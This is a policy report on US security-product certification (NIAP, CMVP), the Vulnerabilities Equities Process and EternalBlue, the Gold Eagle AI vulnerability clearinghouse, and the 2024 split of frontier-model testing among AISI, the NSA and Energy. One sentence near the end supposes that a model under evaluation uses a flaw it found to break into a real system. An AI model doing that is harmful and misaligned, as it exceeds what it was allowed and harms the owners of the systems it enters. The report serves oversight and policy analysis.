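Buyers can rarely tell whether a company has built a cryptographic standard into its product correctly, and they have the same problem with firewalls, operating systems and most other security products. NIST helped set up two programmes that check such products for them. It founded the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) with the NSA in 1997 to cover security products in general. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which dates from 1995, covers the parts of products that do the encryption, and NIST runs it with Canada's Centre for Cyber Security. In both programmes, private laboratories do most of the testing and government staff check their work.

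### How a product gets through NIAP

Before NIAP, the NSA ran its own programme to test and rate commercial products. According to NIST, one aim of the partnership was to move this work to accredited private laboratories. Government Executive's *NIST takes over security evaluation* (1998) described the change as a transfer from the NSA to NIST, which would accredit the laboratories, validate their results and keep the list of approved products. It said the NSA would "remain involved".

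The laboratories test products against the Common Criteria, an international standard that gives governments and companies a shared way to write down security requirements. It also defines seven assurance levels, which measure how much analysis a product has been through, so a product at level 4 isn't necessarily safer than one at level 2. At level 1 the evaluator checks that the product works as specified. Level 4 also includes an independent search for obvious vulnerabilities, and at level 6 the product must resist highly capable attackers.

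GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) describes the process as it worked at the time:

1. An agency can write a *protection profile*, which sets out the security requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall, without prescribing how to meet them.
2. The vendor writes a *security target* for its own product. This describes the product's security functions, the environment it will run in and the assurance level the vendor wants. The vendor may claim that the product meets a profile.
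3. The vendor chooses an accredited laboratory and negotiates a price. The laboratory studies the vendor's documents, tests the product against the security target and writes an evaluation report, which stays private.
4. Government validators review the laboratory's work as it proceeds. If they are satisfied, they publish a shorter validation report and issue a certificate.
5. NIAP adds the product to a public list, and agencies choose from it.

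Ten laboratories held accreditation in 2006. NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program inspects each laboratory, sets it proficiency tests and reviews it every year. Accreditation means a laboratory is competent and follows the relevant standards, but does not guarantee any particular result. The private laboratories could test products only up to level 4, and the NSA had to test anything above that.

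Other countries also accepted NIAP certificates. In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to accept each other's certificates up to level 4, so that a vendor would not have to repeat the evaluation in each country. By February 2006 the arrangement had 22 members, nine of which issued certificates while the rest only accepted them.

In the United States, the main reason to take part was a purchasing rule. From July 2002, the Committee on National Security Systems required commercial security products bought for national security systems to have passed a NIAP evaluation, an equivalent foreign evaluation or CMVP validation. Civilian departments could choose to use the list for their other systems.

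The committee warned that a product on the list was not necessarily secure, because listing meant only that it met the claims in its security target. When a laboratory found a flaw in a feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing the flaw. A buyer who looked only at the certificate would not know which features the evaluation did not cover.

### How the NSA came to run NIAP alone

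By June 2004, NIST had given up most of its part in NIAP. It still accredited the laboratories and worked on some protection profiles outside the partnership, while the NSA ran everything else. *The National Institute for Standards and Technology Computer Security Division* (2004), a report by the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, attributes the change to a lack of money. In 2002 Congress passed two laws that gave NIST more cybersecurity work, but it did not appropriate the funds. Direct funding for NIST's computer security division, which had about 53 staff for all its work, then fell from $11.1 million in 2003 to $9.8 million in 2004.

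The board advised NIST and was arguing for a larger budget, so it had a reason to emphasise the cuts. But two years later the Defense Department gave a similar account in its reply to GAO, complaining of a "significant loss of support" from NIST "due to higher priorities within NIST". Both explanations can be true. NIST had too little money for everything and chose to cut spending on a programme that another agency could afford to continue.

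There seems to have been no formal handover. In October 2004, NIAP's website still described it as a collaboration through which both agencies met their responsibilities under the Computer Security Act. GAO reported in a 2006 footnote that the NSA had taken over all the validation work and that NIST no longer took part.

This affected what NIAP worked on. A joint task force of government and industry concluded in April 2004 that NIAP was concentrating on the needs of the intelligence agencies and that bringing NIST back fully would be critical to its success. It said most customers did not need the expensive features and higher assurance that classified systems require. According to *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria* (Yasin, 2004), NIAP's director, Jean Schaffer, told a conference that October that NIAP wanted to write profiles for a range of environments but lacked the resources, and was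 concentrating on the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. FCW's *Budget puts squeeze on computer security research* (2004) reported that the programme had lost value for civilian agencies and private companies, whose security needs differ from the NSA's.

NIST's remaining role, accrediting laboratories, gave it little influence over any of this. It could reject an incompetent laboratory, but it didn't decide which requirements the laboratories tested.

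### What GAO found in 2006

Schaffer put the price to vendors of a level 2 evaluation, the usual level for firewalls and routers, at $100,000 to $170,000 and the wait at four to six months. For level 4, which covered operating systems, the figures were $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. Before testing could begin, vendors also had to write the documents that the laboratory would examine. Laboratory officials told GAO that this took six months on average.

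By the time a product was approved, the vendor had often replaced it. GAO surveyed 24 departments and agencies, of which 18 had bought NIAP-evaluated products. Ten of the 18 said the products on the list of evaluated products were not the latest versions, and seven said the list lacked products they needed. Vendors could ask NIAP to validate only the changes since the last version, but they first had to join a separate maintenance programme. Helmut Kurth of atsec, which tests products for vendors, said in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) that laboratories could cut testing to as little as two to four weeks if they worked alongside developers instead of waiting for a finished product.

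Private laboratories had taken over the testing, but the government still needed validators to judge their work, and a shortage of them was another bottleneck. The list of evaluated products had grown from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. But in fiscal year 2005 NIAP lost about ten validators, four government employees and the rest contractors. Many of those remaining were close to retirement, and a replacement needed 12 to 24 months of training.

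Fifteen of the 18 agencies told GAO that NIAP had helped them, most often in deciding what to buy. NIAP officials said that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that evaluations led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said the process had improved how they developed products.

However, NIAP could not show how much safer the products had become. Schaffer had claimed in 2004 that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30 percent of products, but the Defense Department later explained that most such figures came from informal queries to the laboratories. NIAP had not systematically collected data on flaws and fixes, which its officials blamed on nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors. Schaffer also said that every product evaluated so far had been approved. Vendors could repair a product or narrow its claims during evaluation,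 so this does not show that the testing was lax, but buyers could learn little from approval alone about which products were better.

GAO recommended that the NSA, working with NIST, offer training to vendors and consider publishing summary figures on the flaws that testing found. In 2010 GAO confirmed that the laboratories were offering training. It closed the recommendation on summary figures as not implemented. The Defense Department had explained in 2007 that NIAP's budget was tight and that its staff had concentrated on redesigning the validation process and charging vendors fees. The shortage of money that had pushed NIST out also left the NSA unable to show whether the programme worked.

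GAO also considered whether to require evaluated products for civilian systems, and warned that this could worsen the shortage of resources. Ten agencies were already voluntarily buying evaluated products for such systems. Critics doubted that the certificates were worth the effort even for sensitive networks. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) reported that vendors found the process too expensive and that security specialists called it a paperwork drill. Neither group thought it had made government software more secure. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Nextgov that the evaluations checked for the necessary security features but did not look for exploitable weaknesses in the rest of the product.

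NIAP continued but changed its approach. Around 2010 it stopped offering evaluations by assurance level and began requiring products to conform to a profile it had approved. These profiles are narrower and more specific to each type of product, which makes results easier to compare. According to NSA's *National Information Assurance Partnership Celebrates 25 Years* (2023), the agency works with industry to secure commercial technology for national security systems and the armed forces. That description does not mention civilian departments, which NIST was supposed to represent.

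### The programme NIST runs with Canada

CMVP is narrower and covers *cryptographic modules*, the hardware or software in a product that encrypts data, makes digital signatures and manages the keys. A module may be a chip in a disk drive or a software library that hundreds of products use. The requirements are in FIPS 140-3, the third and current version of a federal standard. It has four security levels, which cover areas including who may operate the module, how it stores keys and how it resists physical tampering.

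NIST runs the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) with a centre that is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals-intelligence agency and the counterpart of the NSA. Independent laboratories accredited by NIST test each module, and CMVP reviews what they submit (NIST, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*). The test documents go to both governments, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*. NIST and the Canadian centre jointly publish the programme's manual and issue a single certificate each month listing the modules that have passed. In NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026), NIST is the validation authority for the United States and the Canadian centre is the authority for Canada.

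Vendors have a strong reason to take part because American federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information. NIST treats data encrypted by any other module as unencrypted, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* likewise describes unvalidated cryptography as "equivalent to plaintext". The purchasing rule for national security systems also required commercial products that used cryptography to have CMVP validation, so the NSA's customers depended on a programme run by NIST.

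However careful the laboratory, validation checks only whether a module follows the standard, not whether the standard is sound. Modules that used Dual_EC_DRBG, for example, followed a bad standard perfectly.

### The queue in 2025 and 2026

CMVP has had a long backlog. The wait for government review of modules submitted under FIPS 140-3 had reached 728 days by May 2024, according to *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by the consultancy Corsec, which monitored the public lists automatically. The government shortened the queue partly by relying more on the laboratories' assessments. In May 2024 the programme introduced interim validation for modules submitted before that year, which required the laboratory to test the module fully, recommend it and sign a checklist. These certificates lasted two years instead of the usual five.

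Two modules that joined the list in 2025 spent most of their time waiting for review to begin. An Intel module joined in June and waited 250 days, according to the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs, a project that archives certification records. Its review, including the laboratory's answers to questions, took another 91 days. An Amazon module joined in May and waited 329 days, and its review took 48, according to sec-certs. These are only two cases, but they are consistent with CyberScoop's report in early 2026 that the 30 most recent validations had taken 348 days on average. A NIST official said that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, despite staff losses.

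By the end of the year the wait before review had shortened considerably. On 24 November 2026 there were 182 modules on NIST's *Modules In Process List*, which gave details of 174:

| Stage | Modules |
|---|---|
| Waiting for review to begin | 12 |
| In review | 72 |
| Laboratory answering reviewers' comments | 50 |
| CMVP considering the answers | 20 |
| Waiting for the laboratory to resubmit | 15 |
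| Paying fees or completing the certificate | 5 |

Eight of the 12 modules awaiting review had been waiting for less than a month. The other four, all from the memory-chip maker SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. A laboratory must pay NIST's fee before a review can begin, so the delay is not always the government's fault. The list can't show how long the whole process now takes, because it gives only the date each module reached its present stage, and a module can go back and forth several times.

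The delay also affects the move to post-quantum cryptography. SafeLogic, which sells cryptographic software, submitted a module containing NIST's new algorithms on 19 May 2026. It expected validation before the end of the year, according to *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026). In late November CMVP was still considering the laboratory's answers. An agency that wants to adopt the new algorithms needs validated modules containing them, however quickly NIST publishes the standards.

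In a draft published in April, NIST (2026) acknowledged that CMVP had struggled to review modules fast enough to keep up with their number and the speed of software releases. NIST is trying to automate more of the work. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) described the project in an earlier paper, written partly by employees of Cisco and Amazon, which make modules, and of atsec, which tests them. These companies know where the process wastes time, but they also have an interest in making it easier to pass.

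### How the two programmes differ

Both programmes use private laboratories that NIST accredits, but they differ in who controls the steps before and after testing.

| | NIAP | CMVP |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets requirements | NSA, through protection profiles prepared with industry | NIST, through FIPS 140-3 |
| Who tests | Private laboratories | Private laboratories |
| Who reviews the results | NSA | NIST and the Canadian centre |
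| Who issues certificates | NSA | NIST and the Canadian centre jointly |
| What the public can see | Profiles, validation reports and the product list | The standard, certificates and the queue |
| Why vendors take part | Rules for buying products for national security systems | Rules for protecting sensitive government information |

NIST has kept its authority in CMVP even though its partner, Canada's centre, is part of an intelligence agency. The arrangement probably works because NIST writes the standard and both partners need the same service for their own civilian departments. The Canadian centre also contributes staff and expertise but has no authority over American agencies. In NIAP, by contrast, the NSA had both the larger budget and the customers who were required to buy evaluated products. When NIST ran short of money, the NSA had good reason to continue alone, but no particular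 reason to keep working on civilian requirements.

### What carries over to AI models

Accredited laboratories could help a small government institute test more models than its own staff could, and NIST already knows how to accredit them. The government would still need experts to check the work and would have to decide who chooses and pays the laboratory. A laboratory that depends on a few large AI developers for its income might hesitate to give them bad news. Some tests would be too sensitive for most private companies because they involve classified information or working attack methods. NIAP's old division at level 4, with private laboratories below it and the NSA above, is a possible model for sharing that work.

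Published profiles could also be useful for the parts of AI security that change little between models. A profile might specify how a developer protects a model's weights from theft, or how an AI agent proves its identity and records what it does. Developers would know the requirements in advance, outsiders could criticise them, and governments could accept each other's results.

The models themselves are harder to certify. NIAP's evaluations at level 4 took one to two years, whereas an AI company may change a model every week. Evaluators of conventional software can limit their checks to the changes if the security functions sit in a few separate components, a design that GAO noted could make an evaluation cheaper. But further training can alter weights throughout a neural network, and a small adjustment may change its behaviour in unplanned ways, so evaluators would have to repeat many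 of their tests. Kurth's suggestion of testing during development is more promising here, and the institute's agreements with AI companies already allow tests before release.

A dangerous capability also differs from a flaw in a firewall. If a firewall lets through traffic that it should block according to its security target, the laboratory can show the failure and the vendor can repair it. A model that finds serious weaknesses in other people's software may be doing what its developer intended. A laboratory can test a developer's promise that the model will refuse certain requests. But nobody has a complete list of what the model might be able to do, and evaluators who find nothing may simply have used the wrong prompts or tools.

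Withholding a certificate would not deal with the danger either. NIAP and CMVP influence vendors by controlling access to government customers, but a company can still sell an uncertified product to everyone else. That is tolerable for a firewall, where the main risk falls on the buyer, but a model that can break into computers may harm people who have never bought or used it.

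## Handling software vulnerabilities across agencies

A certified product can still contain flaws, and neither NIAP nor CMVP decides what should happen when a federal agency discovers one. Security specialists call a flaw that the maker doesn't know about a *zero-day*, because the maker has had no days to fix it. The agency can tell the maker, who can then write a patch, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. It can't do both for long, because a patch fixes the flaw for everyone who installs it.

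Since 2010 the US government has used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose software vulnerabilities or keep them secret. "Equities" are the interests an agency has at stake. The rules were secret at first. In November 2017 Rob Joyce, the White House Cybersecurity Coordinator and a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, released an unclassified charter, which The Washington Times (2017) called the government's first public explanation of how it decides.

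### The process under the 2017 charter

The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. A flaw enters the process only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. If the vendor already knows about it, it counts as public. The process then has six steps:

1. *Submission.* The agency that holds the flaw sends the secretariat a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or restrict.
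2. *Notification.* Within one business day, the secretariat asks the other agencies whether they have an interest in the matter.
3. *Discussion.* An agency that claims an interest has five business days to accept the recommendation or object. Objectors then have seven business days to seek agreement with the submitting agency. If they fail, they draw up options for the review board.
4. *Decision.* The Equities Review Board meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency. It votes if it cannot reach consensus.
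5. *Appeal.* An agency with an interest can contest the result, which sends the dispute to the National Security Council's committees.
6. *Action.* If the decision is to disclose, an agency informs the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to restrict, the board reconsiders it every year until the flaw becomes public or stops mattering.

The board also has intermediate options. It can limit how agencies use a flaw, secretly warn allied governments, or tell users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

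Ten bodies have seats: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The charter lists the NSA and Cyber Command as parts of Defense's delegation and the FBI as part of Justice's. It lists no component of Commerce, so NIST has no seat of its own and depends on the department's representative. The NSA runs the secretariat under the direction of a White House official (Inside Privacy, *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, 2017).

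Members have to consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether users would install a patch. They compare these risks with the flaw's value for intelligence and police work. They also consider what would happen to American companies and alliances if it came out that the government had known about the flaw.

A classified annex exempts certain flaws from the board's review if they are covered by agreements with partners or connected with sensitive operations. The agency concerned records these itself and reports them to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many there are. A purchase can also keep a flaw from review. In 2016, the FBI paid a contractor to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it could not submit the flaw because it had not bought the technical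 details.

The charter also exempts flaws found through security research or incident response if the finder intends to disclose them quickly. This speeds up repairs, because a researcher who reports a flaw to the government does not have to wait for intelligence agencies to consider whether they want to use it.

### EternalBlue

The best-known flaw that the NSA kept and then lost control of was in SMB, the protocol Windows computers use to share files and printers. When Windows received a certain kind of list through an old version of SMB, it miscalculated the list's length, reserved too little memory and copied the excess over adjacent memory. An attacker who constructed the list carefully could run their own code on the computer without a password and without anyone clicking on anything.

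The NSA built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit this flaw. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later.

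On 12 May, computers in companies and hospitals began to display a ransom demand from WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to copy itself between machines. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June, NotPetya, which they attributed to Russia's military, used the same flaw and stolen passwords to shut down companies around the world. A former White House official put the damage at about $10 billion. Both attacks were recent when the charter came out, and Flashpoint (2017), a security company, described them as background to it.

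WannaCry's victims had two months to install Microsoft's patch, except for users of some old versions of Windows, who had no patch until the attack began. The NSA had known about the flaw for five years before Microsoft released the patch. Earlier disclosure would have reduced the number of vulnerable machines, though it would not have protected everyone, since many organisations patch slowly or never. The government has not said whether the board ever considered this flaw. Under the 2017 charter, the board would review a flaw kept secret for five years about five times, and could decide to keep it secret each time.

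### Criticisms of the process

The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, welcomed the charter but had long wanted to reform what it called a "highly secretive process" (New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017)). The published rules did not show how agencies apply them. In 2015 the NSA claimed to have disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them or how serious the flaws it withheld were. Congress later required annual figures. The number of flaws that agencies withhold is classified, but according to a short unclassified report for fiscal year 2023, they disclosed 39, ten of which they had first considered in earlier years.

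Joyce defended both retention and the process. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he argued that some flaws help the government pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", and that the government is responsible for weighing the risks. The government has to keep a particular flaw secret if it wants to keep using it. The reason for also keeping the total number of retained flaws secret is less clear, since an adversary would learn very little from it.

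The NSA's position is another problem, because it circulates the papers and is also a major user of the flaws. As secretariat it has no extra vote, and its staff understand the material, but it controls much of the information the other members rely on. A bill introduced in 2017 would have put the process into law and made Homeland Security the chair. Congress did not pass it, so a president can still change the rules or abandon them.

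The case for keeping a software flaw secret depends largely on how often somebody else finds the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 zero-day flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose roughly 6 percent of a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined public records of flaws in browsers and other software and put annual rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent. The two studies covered different kinds of flaw, which may explain much of the gap. Neither estimate covers a period when anyone could pay for an AI model to search for flaws. If thousands of people run similar models on the same program, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so each one will stay secret for less time and there will be less reason to keep it.

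### Gold Eagle, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse

The equities board decides whether to disclose flaws that the government has found. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system to help companies and agencies use AI to find and repair flaws. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to keep different teams from scanning the same software, find and confirm flaws, and help get patches written and distributed.

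Participation is voluntary. At a Senate hearing the next day, Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary system would endanger the banks and national security, and said he had seen a stronger draft. Bessent replied that the only change had been to shorten the deadline from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

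The choice of the Treasury was surprising because vulnerability disclosure was already CISA's job. But large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos, and the Treasury oversees the security of the financial sector. Horizon identified three Treasury offices that might run the clearinghouse: one that promotes AI within the department, one that works with banks on cybersecurity, and the office of the chief information officer.

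The administration launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) launch statement described it as joint work by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, using existing authorities and resources. The statement did not mention the NSA. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials refused to name the participating companies. The officials said that government and industry engineers were already sorting and fixing flaws. However, The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that administrators were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaks.

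In August CISA explained that Gold Eagle's software takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards then become cases in VINCE, an online platform that CISA already used for disclosure (ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026)). The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE and contacts the vendors.

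Security specialists doubted the system could handle the volume. Katie Moussouris, who has worked on vulnerability disclosure for decades, said the Carnegie Mellon group lacked enough analysts and reports might wait weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Alex Stamos, a security executive, thought the government should rebuild CISA instead. But Moussouris thought a service that confirmed findings before they reached overworked programmers could be valuable. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard thought the government had an important role in telling people what to do about a flaw (Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026)).

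Funding and legal protection were also uncertain. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An official told reporters that Gold Eagle depended on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. The official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the act was not renewed.

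In a November release reprinted in Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026), the White House listed the clearinghouse among the president's achievements but did not say how many flaws had been received or repaired. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who had helped launch the clearinghouse, had just left. Matishak's *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* (2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over Cairncross's duties until the Senate could confirm a successor. So for now, the head of the intelligence community also holds the White House cyber post that the Treasury must consult about the clearinghouse.

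### Overlaps with CISA and the National Vulnerability Database

CISA's disclosure programme brings together the person who found a flaw and the vendor. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the programme aims for everyone to publish at the same time, so that users get clear instructions when they learn of the flaw. If a vendor does not respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it.

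A published flaw normally receives a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which CISA funds. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then adds a severity score, the type of mistake and the affected products. Many security tools use these details to rank which flaws to patch first. NIST fell badly behind on this work in 2024 and reportedly no longer tries to analyse every entry.

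| | VEP | Gold Eagle | CISA disclosure | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Interagency board, NSA secretariat | Treasury, with CISA and the War Department | CISA, with Carnegie Mellon | NIST |
| Flaws it handles | Unpublished, held by agencies | Mainly unpublished, found with AI | Unpublished, reported by anyone | Published |
| Result | Disclosure or restriction | Confirmed and ranked reports; help with patches | Coordinated repair and announcement | Severity scores and product details |
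| Participation | Required of agencies | Voluntary | Voluntary | None needed |

Gold Eagle and CISA's programme come closest to what GAO calls duplication, since both check reports for the same finders and vendors. Both use VINCE, which reduces the waste. CISA tells people to keep using VINCE directly for "traditional" disclosure, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. But that distinction will become hard to apply as researchers start using AI for part of almost every search.

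The NVD overlaps less with Gold Eagle, because the NVD deals with flaws after they are published and Gold Eagle mostly deals with them before. Both still have to judge how serious a flaw is. Section 2(d) gives NIST no role, so NIST's analysts may have to repeat work that Gold Eagle's engineers have already done. The severity assessments that CISA has published since 2024, partly to make up for NIST's backlog, duplicate the NVD more directly.

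### A flaw found during an AI test

Suppose an evaluator at NIST's AI testing centre gives an unreleased model a set of widely used programs. The model finds a flaw in one of them that lets an attacker take over any computer running it, and the evaluator confirms that the attack works. Neither the vendor nor the public knows about the flaw.

An evaluator that finds a software vulnerability may report it to the vendor, to VINCE or to Gold Eagle. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* describes the agency's authority to receive such reports, but that authority doesn't oblige anyone to send them, and the executive order doesn't oblige the centre to do so either. The centre's contract with the model's developer determines whether the developer must be told first, or must agree before anyone else is told.

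The equities process is the one that may require the centre to report a flaw. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, so the government holds any flaw its staff discover, and Commerce must submit it to the NSA's secretariat unless an exemption applies. The stages before a board meeting can take 13 business days, and the vendor might hear nothing during that time. The centre could argue that its test was security research and that it always meant to disclose quickly. The 2010 rules expressly excused flaws found in open, unclassified research, though the agency still had to notify the secretariat. However, a test of a company's secret model is hardly open research, and the charter was not written with AI evaluations in mind.

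The June order allows developers to give the government early access to powerful models subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements". If those requirements covered the flaws that a model finds, an agency might claim the charter's exemption for partner agreements. Terms meant to protect a company's secrets could then keep the board from learning of a flaw in someone else's software. The developer and the agencies could avoid this by agreeing before the test that the affected vendor will be told.

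Joint tests make it unclear which agency has found the flaw. If an NSA employee is present, either agency could submit it, and the two may make opposite recommendations. The NSA may also find the flaw independently, since it and CISA have reportedly used Mythos to search government code and networks for weaknesses (CPO Magazine). If the test takes place on a classified system, the evaluator may need permission to move even a short description of the flaw to an unclassified system before contacting the vendor.

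Sending the report to Gold Eagle would not settle whether the NSA may exploit the flaw before a patch is ready, because the executive order neither permits nor forbids it. When companies share information under the 2015 information-sharing act, federal agencies may use it only for certain purposes, such as cybersecurity and some criminal investigations. While the act is in force, that limit should protect a company's report from use in foreign espionage, but it does not clearly cover a flaw that government evaluators discovered.

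NIST's database staff do not need to learn about the flaw until it is public. One part of NIST could know about a serious flaw for months while another part published a database without it. This is normal when a vendor needs time to write a patch. If the model used the flaw to break into a real system during the test, the evaluator would also have an incident to report, and Gold Eagle does not replace the channels for reporting incidents.

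The number of flaws may cause more trouble than any single flaw. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the equities process in fiscal year 2023. If one evaluation uncovered 200 confirmed flaws in commercial software and no exemption applied, Commerce would have to submit all of them to a board that normally meets once a month.

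## The 2024 division of labour and the joint testing taskforce

The equities process for software flaws dates from 2010, but no presidential directive divided the testing of AI models between civilian and security agencies until President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Section 3.3 of the memorandum (White House, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) assigns the tests, sets deadlines and specifies who should receive the results. President Trump later rescinded the memorandum, but the interagency taskforce that grew out of it was still working in May 2026.

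The AI Safety Institute (AISI) at NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when Biden's memorandum made it the main contact for the rest of the industry too. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the August 2024 agreements as memorandums of understanding that would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks.

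### Who was to do what

AISI was to lead unclassified testing, while other agencies were to do classified testing in the fields they knew best. Companies could refuse either kind. The memorandum's deadlines are set in days from signature, which gives the following dates.

| Task | Responsible | Role of others | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers on voluntary testing | AISI | None stated | Ongoing |
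| Unclassified tests of at least two frontier models before release | AISI | Developers have to agree | 22 April 2025 |
| Guidance for developers on testing and managing risks | AISI | None stated | 22 April 2025 |
| Ability to run classified tests of models' use in cyberattacks | NSA, through its AI Security Center (AISC) | Coordination with AISI | 21 February 2025 |
| Ability to test for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Close coordination with AISI and the NSA | 21 February 2025 |
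| First nuclear and radiological evaluation of a frontier model | Energy | None stated | 22 April 2025 |
| Roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI together | Defense and others consulted | 22 May 2025 |
| Pilot project with facilities for those tests | Energy | Homeland Security advises on threats and results | 21 July 2025 |
| First annual reports to the President | AISI on its findings, Energy on nuclear risks | Both go through the national security adviser | 21 July 2025 |

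Frontier models are the most capable models of their day. AISI had to test whether they could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. Where appropriate, its unclassified tests would also cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

The NSA's cyber task, set out in two sentences, was to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far a misused model could accelerate offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy's instructions are much longer. Its nuclear agency, NNSA, needed computers for classified and unclassified tests, regularly updated automated evaluations, and an interface through which human experts could query a model. It also needed technical and legal arrangements for moving a company's model into its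 facilities quickly and securely. NNSA had to finish its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it. It would test the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, with extra training that might bring out more ability.

Section 3.3 has no such instructions for getting a model to the NSA. A model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so a company might reasonably want to know where an intelligence agency would keep them and who could copy them before agreeing to a classified test.

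The Department of Energy leads on nuclear risk for a practical reason. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, and an evaluator without access to that information may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is correct. AISI would therefore have struggled to lead this work even with more staff.

Energy, Homeland Security and AISI were to agree on a roadmap for classified chemical and biological testing, which was not assigned to any single agency. The roadmap was to set out how much testing to do and in what order. It also had to address the risk that others would mistake the tests for weapons development. The United States has joined treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, and a secret government project that involves asking a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous could look like a violation.

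Agencies also kept the right to test any model they were thinking of buying. An agency that wanted to use a model for intelligence or military purposes was responsible for judging whether it was suitable; AISI was not. One model could therefore go through cyber tests by both AISI and the NSA, as well as a purchaser's tests, in the same month. This is overlap in GAO's terms, and probably a sensible amount of it, since a military buyer cares about reliability on its own tasks as well as danger to the public.

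### How results were supposed to travel

Every agency that ran or funded AI safety tests had to share the results with AISI within 30 days of finishing, as far as classification rules allowed. AISI would give its own findings to the national security adviser and the developer, and to other agencies "as appropriate". If any agency concluded that a model could be used to significantly harm public safety, AISI would be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending what to do.

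Under these duties, information went mostly to AISI. The NSA had a deadline for sharing with the institute, but the institute had none for sharing with the NSA. However, AISI and Energy each had to send the President an annual report, and section 3.3 required none from the NSA. AISI's report would summarise assessments it had conducted or received, so it might omit anything the NSA had withheld as too sensitive. The NSA could brief the White House directly, and the memorandum had a classified annex that may have dealt with this.

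Suppose the NSA had found that a new model could reproduce an attack method that a foreign service was using. The agency would have had to give AISI the result within 30 days, but it could have withheld details that would expose how it knew about the foreign service. AISI would then have had to warn the developer without fully explaining the danger, which would have left the developer's engineers with little to work with. The developer could also have released the model before the 30 days ended, because the memorandum gave nobody the power to delay a release.

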